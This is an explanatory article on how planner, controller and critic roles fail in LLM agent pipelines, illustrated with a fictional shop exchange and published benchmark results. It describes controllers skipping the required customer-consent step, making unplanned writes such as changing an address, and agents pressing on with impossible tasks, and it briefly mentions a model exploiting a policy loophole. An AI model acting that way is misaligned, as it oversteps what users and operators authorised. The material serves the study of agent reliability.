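# Planner, controller and critic failures in LLM agent pipelines

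## The three roles and how they pass work to one another

An LLM agent is software that carries out a task by running a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text in reply to text, in a loop with tools. The model can't look up or change an order by itself, for example, so it writes a tool call, which is the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

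Many agents divide the job among three roles. The planner interprets the user's request and writes the steps. The controller carries out the steps by calling tools, and the critic accepts or rejects the result. The planner can mistake one kind of task for another, the controller can act outside the plan, and the critic can reject correct work. These failures look much alike to the user, who sees only that something went wrong. Telling them apart requires the trace, which is the full record of a run's messages, plans, tool calls, tool results and verdicts.

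### One run, from request to release

In a fictional case, a customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for the white one instead. The shop's rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a published test that simulates a store with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In the test, an agent serves customers played by another language model and has to follow a written store policy.

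The run begins with the planner's objective label, which states what kind of task the request is. Here the correct label is "exchange". The label determines the plan, the tools and the test of success. In τ-bench, returns and exchanges are separate functions. The return function needs the order, the items and a payment method for the refund, while the exchange function also needs the replacement items. The store allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so acting on the wrong label can use up the customer's only chance.

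The right label can also change during a conversation. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test run in which a simulated customer first asks to return a damaged office chair, then chooses an exchange, so the label "return," which was correct for the opening message, is wrong by the end.

Some planners check whether they have enough information before they commit to anything. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, describe a system named HEART whose planner first outputs either "sufficient" or "insufficient", and in the second case sends the user a question about the missing detail. If the shop sold two white lamps, this is where the question would belong. Otherwise the planner writes the plan:

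1. Authenticate the customer, by email or by name and zip code.
2. Find the order.
3. Check eligibility: the order has the status "delivered", and the white lamp is in stock and is a variant of the same product.
4. List the details of the exchange and obtain an explicit "yes".
5. Make the exchange.
6. Report it to the customer.

The controller now carries out the listed steps in order. Steps 1 to 3 only read from the store's database, and steps 4 and 6 are messages. Step 5, a tool call, is the only state-changing action. The test's retail store has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not, and the policy requires the customer's "yes" before any consequential write. The successor test, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps that rule. The exchange function returns an error if the replacement is unavailable, if the payment method is not on the customer's profile, or if a gift card cannot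 cover the price difference. But it has no input for the customer's consent, so step 5 still works if the controller skips step 4.

If the critic accepts the output, the system releases it to the customer. If the critic rejects it, the system tries again, and designs differ on which role makes the next attempt. In HEART, a rejection goes back to the planner with a diagnosis, and the planner may revise the plan up to three times before the system returns a failure report. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, which first lets the controller repeat the same step, up to three attempts by default, and only then asks for a new plan. This explicit change to the plan is called replanning, and afterwards the controller should be judged against the new plan. Neither approach undoes actions already taken. A critic that rejects the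 lamp run after step 5 can hold back the report to the customer, but the order in the database has already changed.

The planner fails if it takes "arrived cracked" as the point of the message and labels the request a return, so that the customer gets a refund and no white lamp. The controller fails if it has the right label and plan but makes the exchange before the customer agrees. The critic fails if the customer agreed and the exchange went through but it rejects the run anyway, for example because it checked for a refund and found none.

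### What each role receives

None of the three roles has the whole picture, and systems differ a good deal in what they withhold.

The planner usually has the widest view of the request. It gets the user's words, a list of the tools and whatever has happened so far, but at the start it lacks the facts of the case. In τ-bench the agent can read the database only through tool calls, so a planner that labels the lamp request on arrival does so before any tool call has confirmed that the order exists.

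The controller often receives little information. In the plan-then-execute pattern that *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) sets out for engineers, it receives one step at a time. VeriMAP hides the user's original task from its controllers to keep each subtask small enough for a cheap model. In AgentFlow, which *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the controller's only formal inputs are the planner's chosen action and the set of tools. HEART's controller can read the user's request, but only to find values such as an order number, and its instructions forbid it to replace the tool that the planner picked.

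The controller's instructions matter as much as its inputs. The controller prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tells the model to follow the plan step by step, work out missing values from earlier tool results, and not stop to ask the user. That is sensible for a research task, but in the lamp run it would conflict with step 4, which requires the controller to stop and ask.

Critics vary the most of the three roles. AgentFlow's critic receives the user's query, the latest result and the record of the run so far. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), the critic in one team of agents gets the proposed answer and the reasoning behind it. HEART's critic gets the result, the plan step and the tool's specification, but the user's query is not among its formal inputs. This is a little odd, because one of its four criteria is whether the values in the tool call agree with the user's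 original intent, which it can judge only through the planner's wording of the step. VeriMAP's critic depends on the planner even more, because the planner writes the checks, some as Python code and some as plain-language instructions. The critic applies them to the output and rejects it if any check fails. If the planner had labelled the lamp request a return, this kind of critic would check only whether the return was made correctly.

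Critics also differ in when they act and in what their "no" means, and both differences affect how to read any figure about them. Del Rosario and colleagues place their optional critic between planner and controller, where it inspects the plan before anything runs, and *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* does the same. Such a critic can catch a bad plan for the lamp but has no exchange to judge. AgentFlow's critic gives a negative signal whenever the evidence so far is not enough to answer the query, which may be right on the first turn of a long task. That "no" only keeps the loop going, unless the critic gives it on finished work, in which case it is a full rejection.

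### Correct or incorrect, accepted or rejected

A verdict on finished work can turn out in four ways.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output satisfies the request** | Correct acceptance: the exchange is in place and the customer hears about it | False rejection, or mis-rejection: the exchange is in place and the critic sends the work back |
| **Output does not satisfy the request** | False acceptance: the shop has issued a refund and the customer reads that all is settled | Correct rejection: the critic notices the refund before the report goes out |

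The running system can see which column a run belongs in, but not which row. Finding the row takes ground truth, an independent test of correctness that researchers build and live deployments mostly lack. In τ-bench, the ground truth is a goal state of the database, written in advance for each task and never shown to the agent. A run scores 1 if the final database matches the goal state and the agent's messages contain every required piece of information, and 0 otherwise. The database comparison is based on what happened, regardless of what the agent reported. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent's closing message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

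Ground truth can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer and still score 1, because the database ends up in the right state. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench and got the simulated customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test scored the run as a failure. If a critic approved that run, its approval would be counted as a false acceptance.

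### Where the division came from

The practice of pairing a planner with a separate critic comes largely from doubts about language models' ability to plan. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans. In its tests, only about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote would run without errors and reach the goal. Self-checking made results worse on a graph-colouring puzzle, because the model failed to recognise correct colourings it had already produced and moved on to wrong ones, an early case of false rejection. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so this evidence is dated, but the architecture is still in use. In the paper's framework, LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan and a bank of critics outside the model accepts it or sends it back with comments. All of this happens before execution, so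 LLM-Modulo has no controller. Its "Meta Controller" runs no tools and only gathers the critics' comments into the next prompt.

In *OctoTools*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated planning from code-writing. They argued that earlier systems made errors because one model had to both choose the next step and write the exact code for it. Their planner first summarizes the query's objective, the skills it needs and the relevant tools. At each step, it then names a sub-goal and a tool in plain words. A separate controller converts this into a Python script, runs it and stores the action, script and result together. A "context verifier" checks the accumulated record to determine whether the problem is solved or the planner should take another turn. Across 16 benchmarks, OctoTools beat GPT-4o working alone by 9.3% on average, and it beat three competing frameworks with the same tools by up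 to 10.6%. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the benefit of separating the planner from the controller.

AgentFlow, which shares several authors with OctoTools, kept the arrangement and trained the planner while the rest of the system was running. By 2026 Anthropic was using a planner, a "generator" and an "evaluator" to build complete applications in coding sessions that lasted several hours.

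Many systems have only two roles. *Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner to lay out tool calls as a graph, with arrows showing which result feeds which call, and GPT-4o executes the graph. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AgentFlow's) presents ConPAct, which pairs a planner with an "actor". Neither system has a separate critic.

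The vocabulary never settled, as a comparison of these systems shows.

| System | Planner | Controller | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo (Kambhampati and colleagues) | the LLM | none | critics, verifiers |
| OctoTools (Lu and colleagues) | planner | executor | context verifier |
| AgentFlow (Li and colleagues, 2025) | planner | executor | verifier |
| VeriMAP (Xu and colleagues) | planner | executor | verifier |
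| *Beyond ReAct* (Wei and colleagues) | planner | executor | none |
| HEART (Jin and colleagues) | planner | router and tool wrappers | verifier |
| ConPAct (Li and colleagues, 2026) | planner | actor | none |
| Agent team in *Do More Agents Help?* | planner | solver | verifier |
| Anthropic's coding system | planner | generator | evaluator |

The term "router" is ambiguous. In HEART it means the controller, but elsewhere it means the component that classifies incoming requests, which is the planner's work. "Orchestrator" is safer. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a study of how to assign blame for failed runs, uses it for the planner and "executor" for the controller.

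### One model can play every part

A role is a function in the pipeline, not necessarily a separate model. HEART runs all its roles on one small model, Qwen3-8B. AgentFlow starts all its modules from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trains only the copy that plans. VeriMAP uses GPT-4.1 as planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as controller. Del Rosario and colleagues note that a controller can be a few lines of fixed code with no model.

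*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) states the point formally. If all the agents in a workflow share one base model, a single model that switches its system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its input) from role to role will produce the same distribution of transcripts, provided it receives the same visible context and tool results at each step. The condition about context is essential. VeriMAP's controller, for example, works without the user's original task, so a single model that kept the whole conversation in view while playing controller would be running a different design.

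Two roles that run on the same model can still interpret a situation differently. Li and colleagues had ConPAct's planner and actor look at the same screen of a puzzle game and each fill in a form describing the game's state, without seeing the other's form. The two forms contradicted each other at 26.5% of handoffs when both roles used Claude Opus 5, and at 41.6% when both used GPT-5.6-sol. Chance variation in the model's answers does not account for this. When the researchers sampled each role repeatedly on fixed screens, Opus 5's answers disagreed between roles 22.8 percentage points more often than they did within a role.

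Critics raise the opposite concern, because a critic that shares the planner's model may agree with it too readily. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore advise giving an automated critic a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

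## When the planner mislabels the task

When the planner assigns the wrong objective label, every later step can still look correct. If it mistakes the lamp request for a return, a flawless return plan that is carried out exactly will pass every check the planner wrote for it.

### What counts as a wrong label

A label is wrong if completing the labelled task would leave the user's request unsatisfied even when the plan, the tools and the controller all work. The request includes everything the user has said up to that point. The label "return" is wrong because a successful return would still leave the customer without the white lamp. This test distinguishes a wrong label from four similar problems.

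A planner can label the task correctly and still write a bad plan. If it writes "exchange" but forgets to check that the white lamp is in stock, the label is still correct, because a better exchange plan would have worked. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It counts a misreading of the user's objective as a "goal understanding error" and has separate categories for broken constraints, faulty logic and misused tools. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, also has a category for plans based on a misreading of the user's intent.

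When a request is ambiguous, the planner can make a different mistake, which is to commit to a label without asking the customer what they want. For example, "My lamp is broken, please sort it out" could be a request for a return, an exchange or perhaps a repair, and nothing the customer has said settles which. Test designers can confuse this mistake with mislabeling, because they know what the simulated customer wants and may mark a label as wrong even though no reader could have ruled it out from the message.

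If the exchange function is offline, "exchange" is still the right label for the request, and the agent should tell the customer it can't be done. Agents are bad at this. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,036 impossible tasks, made by taking solvable tasks and removing the tools that every successful run had used. The models were instructed to judge feasibility before starting and to answer with a stop signal if a required tool was missing. They carried on anyway in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. A planner mislabels the task if it finds no exchange tool and calls the request a return because it can process returns. Carrying on with an impossible task isn't in itself mislabelling, since the model may have understood what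 the user wanted.

Finally, in systems that keep a specialised agent for each kind of task, a correct label can go to the wrong agent. Someone reading the trace afterwards can tell this from a wrong label only if the trace contains the label. In *Agent WARPP* (2025), a customer-service system, the orchestrator prompt puts the label in the trace by making the model call a function with the name of the customer's intent before it hands the conversation over. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) uses a fixed table to determine which agent handles each of 29 intents, so a wrong agent points to a wrong intent or a mistake in the table.

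### Cases that strain the definition

The customer might ask for the white lamp and also for a new delivery address. The label "exchange" covers only the first request. It is wrong by the test above, because a perfect exchange would leave the address unchanged. But "incomplete" is a more useful description than "wrong", because the fix is to add a second label rather than replace the first.

A wrong label can also lead to the right action. Kim and colleagues define more intents than agents, so confusing two intents that share an agent doesn't change which agent runs. *MindTrellis* (2026), a tool for building visual maps of knowledge with an AI, sorts each user input into three intents but has only two components to send it to. When two researchers checked all 152 inputs from its user study, the confusion they singled out, between reading from the map and changing it, happened 4 times. A harmless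 wrong label is still worth recording because a later change to the tools can make it harmful, but a test that scores only the final state of a database, as τ-bench does, won't detect it.

A customer's intent can change during the conversation, as it did for the customer with the office chair, so a label that was correct at first becomes wrong if the planner doesn't update it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated bank, airline and shop customers who switch goals partway through, often announcing the switch. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged the new goal without passing the customer to a human in 92.2% of switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 79.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns. All three models are now old. Acknowledging a switch also doesn't guarantee handling it well, since Claude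 acknowledged fewer switches than GPT-4o but had a higher overall task score, 69.9% against 59.5%.

The hardest case is a question that looks like an order. "Could I swap this for the white one?" may be a request for an exchange or a query about the shop's rules. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, counts it as a failure when an agent takes a question, a comparison or a request for a draft as permission to act. This also fits the definition of a mislabeled task, because the label has the right subject but the wrong kind of task. If the customer only wanted to know the rules, the agent will have sent a lamp they didn't ask for.

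A benchmark can also mislabel the task and fail an agent that did what the user asked. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 44 users, each of whom reworded existing web tasks in their own way. Some users asked for a draft, or wanted to review the result before the agent sent anything. Agents that stopped as asked failed the automatic check because the original task required sending. These stops made up 11.2% of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than runs with the original wording.

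### Why planners choose the wrong label

The simplest planners match keywords, so they can mislabel a task because of its wording. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, tested keyword rules on 351 requests like those engineers send to an IT monitoring system. Most of the requests for data used phrases such as "Show me" or "Display". The rules sent these to the agent that draws charts, or to no agent, instead of to the agent that writes data queries.

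*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with 26 test cases, separate from the fault-injection experiments that take up most of the paper. Each case has a written description and surface flags, simple markers attached to the task. In 16 "aligned" cases, the flags agree with the description. In 10 "adversarial" cases, the flags are missing or misleading, but the description is clear. The router must choose among four ways of handling the task: call a tool directly, run code, break the task into parts, or reason without tools.

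| Router | Aligned (16 cases) | Adversarial (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same route | 25% | 20% |
| Keyword and flag rules | 100% | 0% |
| Word matching on the description | 88% | 100% |
| LLM (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 100% |

With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rules' score of zero runs up to 28%, and the interval for a perfect score runs down to 72%. Chen and colleagues also wrote the correct answers themselves and designed the adversarial cases as a worst case for flags, so the 0% was close to guaranteed and can't show how often real requests mislead the rules. Strictly speaking, their four routes are not objectives, because the experiment assumes the system has already understood the request.

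The word-matching router compares the words of the description with a fixed example text for each route. It uses no language model and no training, yet it got all ten adversarial cases right. The rules failed on those cases because they relied on the flags rather than the description. The word-matching router got two of the aligned cases wrong, where the flags were more reliable.

A label set can also be too coarse for the request. A shop whose list contained "return" but not "exchange" would mislabel the lamp message every time, however good its model. Some routers have no way to report a poor fit. *KumbhDoot* (2026), an assistant for visitors to mass gatherings, stores about 520 example queries, each carrying one of 26 intents, and gives a new query the intent of the most similar example:

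*î* = arg max over *i* of ⟨φ(*q*), **e**ᵢ⟩, and the label is *y* of *î*

Here φ(*q*) is the new query *q* turned into a list of numbers, **e**ᵢ is the corresponding list for example *i*, and the angle brackets measure how similar the two lists are. The formula always uses the most similar example, so it returns an intent even for a query that resembles none of them. KumbhDoot keeps the similarity score as a measure of confidence, and a designer could set a minimum score below which the system asks the user.

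A system that allows only one label per request will mislabel every request that has several parts. Kim and colleagues measured this effect on 120 Korean questions about health-checkup results. A typical question asks how blood pressure has changed, whether the trend is worrying, and what to change in daily life. The questions required 277 agent runs, an average of 2.31 per question. The system ran 33.2% of the required agents when the classifier had to name a single intent, and 98.9% when it could name up to four.

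Much of that gap is unavoidable, since one agent per question can cover at most 120 of the 277 needed agents, or 43%. But having to pick only one label also seems to make the pick worse. The precision figures imply that, when forced to pick one, the planner chose an agent the question didn't need in 28 of the 120 cases, even though nearly every question needed at least two. With a free choice, only about 6 of the 280 agents it chose were unneeded.

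Better coverage improved the answers much less than these numbers suggest. On a scale from 0 to 2, the main LLM judge gave an average of 1.695 with one intent and 1.797 with several, and three other judges found slightly larger gains. Critical failures were about as common either way, at 15.0% and 13.3%. The extra agents doubled the cost and made users wait 31% longer. The improvement was probably small because an agent that sees the whole question answers some of the parts that belong to other agents. That works for advice but wouldn't work in the shop, where an exchange agent can't change a delivery address by writing a better answer.

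Routing rules can also mislabel a task that an LLM would have labeled correctly. Siddharth and colleagues evaluated, as the deployed design, a router that applies keyword rules first and consults an LLM only if no rule matches. On its own, the LLM sent most of the data requests to the right agent, but in the combined router a less accurate rule often matched first, so the LLM was not consulted.

Overall accuracy obscured the problem because 289 of the 351 requests were of one type, schema mapping, and almost all of those began with the word "map". A router that ignored its input and always answered "schema mapping" would score 82%. Macro-F1 is stricter because it scores each class separately, counting both missed and wrong assignments, and then averages the classes with equal weight. The same router would get a macro-F1 of 0.23. The LLM alone reached 94.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.827,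 and the combined router did slightly worse on both. A program rather than people assigned the correct labels in this dataset, and only 30 of the requests were data queries, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Some overrides are justified. KumbhDoot checks each query against a list of emergency phrases before it does anything else, which is defensible because a missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm. Kim and colleagues use rules more cautiously. If a question contains explicit cues for an intent that the model left out, a rule adds that intent, but it can't remove any that the model chose.

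### How often planners misread the goal

The studies above chose requests that were misleading or had several parts, so they can't show how often planners mislabel ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They gave 12 models 1,109 tasks that call for a complete plan in advance, and 900 that start from a partly finished run and call for the next one to three actions. An LLM judge marked each kind of error. The table shows the share of cases with each error for the three strongest models.

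| Model | Setting | Misread goal | Broken constraint | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | whole plan | 0.3% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | next actions | 3.9% | 5.9% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | whole plan | 1.1% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | next actions | 4.2% | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | whole plan | 1.0% | 24.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | next actions | 3.0% | 3.9% | 16.2% |

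In whole plans, misread goals are rare compared with the other errors. Even GPT-4o, which got only 19.5% of its whole plans right, misread the goal in just 1.7% of them. Understanding the user's goal is evidently much easier than planning how to reach it. Misread goals are more common in the partly finished runs, where for two of the three models they are nearly as frequent as broken constraints. This may be because the model has to keep track of the goal through a record full of tool results.

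These models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But the requests were probably easier to read than real ones, because Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to enrich the queries. Their unsolvable tasks suggest how the models handle less detailed requests. The three models refused self-contradictory requests 65% to 80% of the time. Although they seldom misread a stated goal, they often guessed when essential information was missing. GPT-5 refused 40% of those requests, Gemini 3 Pro 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 19%.

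PersonaCUABench tests newer models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on less tidy requests. Rewording the tasks in the users' own voices cut average completion from 0.689 to 0.441. Yet of the runs that lost points, Li and colleagues attribute only 2.1% to the agent never acting on a stated requirement. In 17.1%, the user had never mentioned the missing requirement. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. This last group could include some misreadings, since an agent can act on a requirement without understanding it.

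*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) pairs a planner that writes sub-goals with a controller that carries them out, and sorts failed runs by cause. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, bad sub-goals again caused few failures, 2 of 54 (3.7%) on familiar kinds of task and 4 of 68 (5.9%) on unfamiliar ones.

These percentages can't be meaningfully averaged with the 0% in OrchestraBench. ALFWorld states the goal in the task description, so the planner has no customer's message to classify. It writes the next sub-goal, after training on expert sub-goals from the same game. The percentages are also shares of all failures, so frequent failures elsewhere in the system make the planner's share smaller. The system runs on small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and completed only about half to three-fifths of the ALFWorld tasks. With a perfect controller, the same planner errors would explain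 every remaining failure. Park and Kwon's result is a good reason to work on their controller first, but it is weak evidence about planners that have to work out what a customer wants.

### Catching a wrong label

The easiest check is to tell the user what the system is about to do. Step 4 of the lamp plan already does this, since the agent must list the details and get a "yes". A customer waiting for a white lamp would notice the mistake if the message proposed a refund to the original card. This check works even when the planner has mislabeled the task with high confidence, whereas the planner asks a clarifying question only if it detects that something is unclear.

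An agent can ask the user to confirm the task too often. On the new retail tasks in AgentChangeBench, GPT-4o's communication score was only 11.4%, which Rana and colleagues attribute to repeated requests for confirmation that crowded out the information customers needed. Restating the task once, just before the first state-changing action, provides most of the benefit with little of the annoyance.

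Clarifying questions suit ambiguous requests, and a timely answer can greatly improve the agent's chance of success. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing, switched off the agent's ability to ask, and supplied the missing piece at a fixed point in the run. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. On a set of short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, that chance was 0.40 without the information and 0.80 when the agent had it from the start. Supplying it 10% of the way through gave 0.78, but supplying it at 30% gave only 0.50, and by 70% it no longer helped.

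Other missing information can come later. Supplying a missing data source, for example, was still slightly worthwhile halfway through a run. Goals need to be clear earlier because every action depends on them. These runs lasted only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action, and the label is best settled before the work begins.

Models don't do this on their own. In 300 further sessions on simulated office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this reluctance to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions rather than to recognise when they need to ask one.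 In earlier tests reviewed in *AgentAbstain* (2026), models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as conversations got longer, and agents tended to invent missing values instead of requesting them.

Newer models still have this problem. The nine models in PersonaCUABench asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, or about one every five or six runs. Only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out.

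Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help either. In Li and colleagues' test, this changed its completion score on the reworded tasks from 0.434 to 0.421. On action tasks in their original wording, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. Part of that fall may be unfair to the agent, since the checker gives no credit for respecting those constraints.

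This result is compatible with the one from Gulati and colleagues because they gave the agent exactly the fact it lacked, while the agents in PersonaCUABench had to work out what to ask and mostly asked about something else. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, sets two conditions for a useful question: the answer must affect whether the task succeeds, and the user must be able to give it. "Would you like a refund or the white lamp?" meets both conditions, but "Which return code applies?" fails the second.

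Clarifying questions also change how users review the assistant's responses. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the limit was one week. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. Those who had answered questions were more likely to accept a faulty response when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

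The errors in that experiment were broken requirements rather than wrong labels. The people who answered questions also got recommendations tailored to their answers, so the questions alone may not explain the effect. Still, the finding is a concern for a system that relies on the user's "yes" as a safeguard, because a customer who has just answered "the white one, please" may read the confirmation in step 4 less carefully and miss that it describes a refund.

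Errors can be easier to catch if the label set allows several labels or none. The Agent WARPP prompt contains a closed list of intents and instructs the model to request clarification when the intent is unclear and to explain which services are available when nothing on the list fits. Such instructions alone may not be enough, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested also had an explicit way to stop and often didn't use it.

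The last check compares the label with the user's original words, so a critic that sees only the planner's version of the request cannot perform it. The check need not take much compute. The word matcher in OrchestraBench used no language model, and a similar matcher could run beside the planner and trigger a question to the user whenever their labels differ. The rule that Kim and colleagues use to add omitted intents is a simple version of the same idea.

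Sun and colleagues tested a more thorough check on 200 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Three older models each wrote a plan, and Gemini 3 Pro graded it and named the kinds of error it found, including misread goals. The model then revised its plan once before acting. Average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.03 to 0.07 compared with carrying out the unrevised plan. Corrected labels probably account for little of that gain, because these models rarely misread a goal. The grader was also told not to leak the answers, which suggests it had information about the correct outcome that a live system would lack.

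## When the controller leaves the plan

Suppose the planner labels the lamp request "exchange" and writes all six steps correctly. The controller receives those steps as text, along with a set of tools. In many systems that text is the only link between the plan and what the controller does, because the harness runs any tool call the controller writes, even one that isn't in the plan.

### What counts as a deviation

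The controller deviates from the current plan when it omits, reorders, replaces or adds steps. Whether a deviation is an error depends on what the step was for and whether the shop can undo the result.

Skipping step 4, the customer's "yes", is an error even if the customer would have agreed, because the store's policy requires that consent and allows only one exchange per order. Skipping the stock check in step 3 is less serious. At worst, the customer agrees to an exchange that then fails with an error.

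Some reordering is harmless, such as looking up the stock of white lamps before finding the order. But if the controller makes the exchange first and asks afterwards, the question is useless, even though all six steps appear in the trace. Finding the order before authenticating the customer is also an error, although both steps only read from the database, because the person writing may not be the person who bought the lamp.

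A controller can substitute one action for another and stay within the plan. Step 1 allows authentication by email or by name and zip code, so a controller that fails with one can try the other. Calling the return function instead of the exchange function departs from the plan, and the customer gets a refund but no lamp. The customer would get the same result if the planner had mislabelled the task, but the label in the trace is correct, so the fault is in the controller.

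Additions are the hardest to judge by a general rule. After the exchange, the controller might reread the order to confirm that its status has changed, a good habit that agents would be worse without if a test penalised it. Most extra reads are harmless, although they take time and fill the model's context, and reading somebody else's account would breach privacy. But if the controller also changes the customer's default address because the message mentioned a new flat, it has made a write that nobody planned or approved.

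Deviation also differs from replanning, in which the plan is explicitly changed before the controller acts. Suppose the controller finds at step 3 that the white lamp is sold out. If it reports this and the planner replaces the remaining steps with the offer of a refund, a return complies with the plan. The controller deviates if it makes the return on its own initiative, even though the database ends in the same state. A reader of the trace can tell the two apart only if the harness records every version of the plan.

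The controller needs a way to ask for that change. In the ordinary planner-actor setup that Li and colleagues compared with ConPAct, the actor attaches a status to every action: continue, achieved, impossible, stuck or changed. Any status except "continue" returns control to the planner, but only after the harness runs the proposed action. An actor that reports "stuck" therefore still acts once more, which matters little in a puzzle game but could matter a lot in a shop.

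Finally, a controller can faithfully carry out a bad plan. If the planner omitted the consent step, a controller that completed the other five steps followed the plan, and the planner needs the fix. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores "plan adherence" separately from "plan quality" because an agent can adhere perfectly to a plan that does not solve the user's problem.

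### Measuring compliance

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, give a formula for compliance and apply it to agents that repair software. Their standard plan has four phases. The agent finds the relevant code (navigation), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), edits the code (patch) and tests the result (validation). A program assigns each action in the trace to a phase, or to none of them, and calculates three scores:

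- **Phase coverage** = planned phases that appear in the run ÷ phases in the plan
- **Phase order** = the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned order ÷ phases in the plan
- **Phase fidelity** = phases in the plan ÷ (phases in the plan + kinds of activity outside it)

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

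In one run, the agent navigated to the code, patched it and submitted the result, but the patch did not fix the bug. The agent completed two of the four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Order is also 0.5, because those two phases were in the right sequence and the formula divides by all four. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. Overall compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. In another failed run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug first, then looked at the code, patched it and validated the patch. Coverage and fidelity are 1 and order is 0.75, so overall compliance is about 0.91.

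An omitted phase lowers both coverage and order, so the formula punishes omission more than it punishes reordering. It also gives every phase the same weight, which has odd results if one applies it to the lamp plan with each of the six steps as a phase:

| What the controller does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the lamp without asking | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.89 |
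| Exchanges the lamp, then asks | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Follows the plan and adds one harmless kind of read | 1 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.95 |

The second and third runs get almost the same score, though one breaks the store's policy and the other does nothing wrong. Forgetting the closing message would lower the score exactly as much as forgetting to ask for consent. The formula is useful for describing how an agent works, but to use it as a safety check, a store would have to give some steps much more weight than others.

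Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compare each run with the individual steps of its plan. Their program removes plan text that doesn't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to an action in the trace. A run passes only if every step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. Extra actions between matches are allowed. In an example from a household game, the agent plans to fetch a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The run passes even though the agent has to visit two countertops to find the mug.

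This rule suits harmless reads, but it equally allows harmful additions, such as the unplanned change of address in the lamp example. The program also doesn't check whether an action worked, and it gives a run that completes nine of ten steps the same fail as one that completes none.

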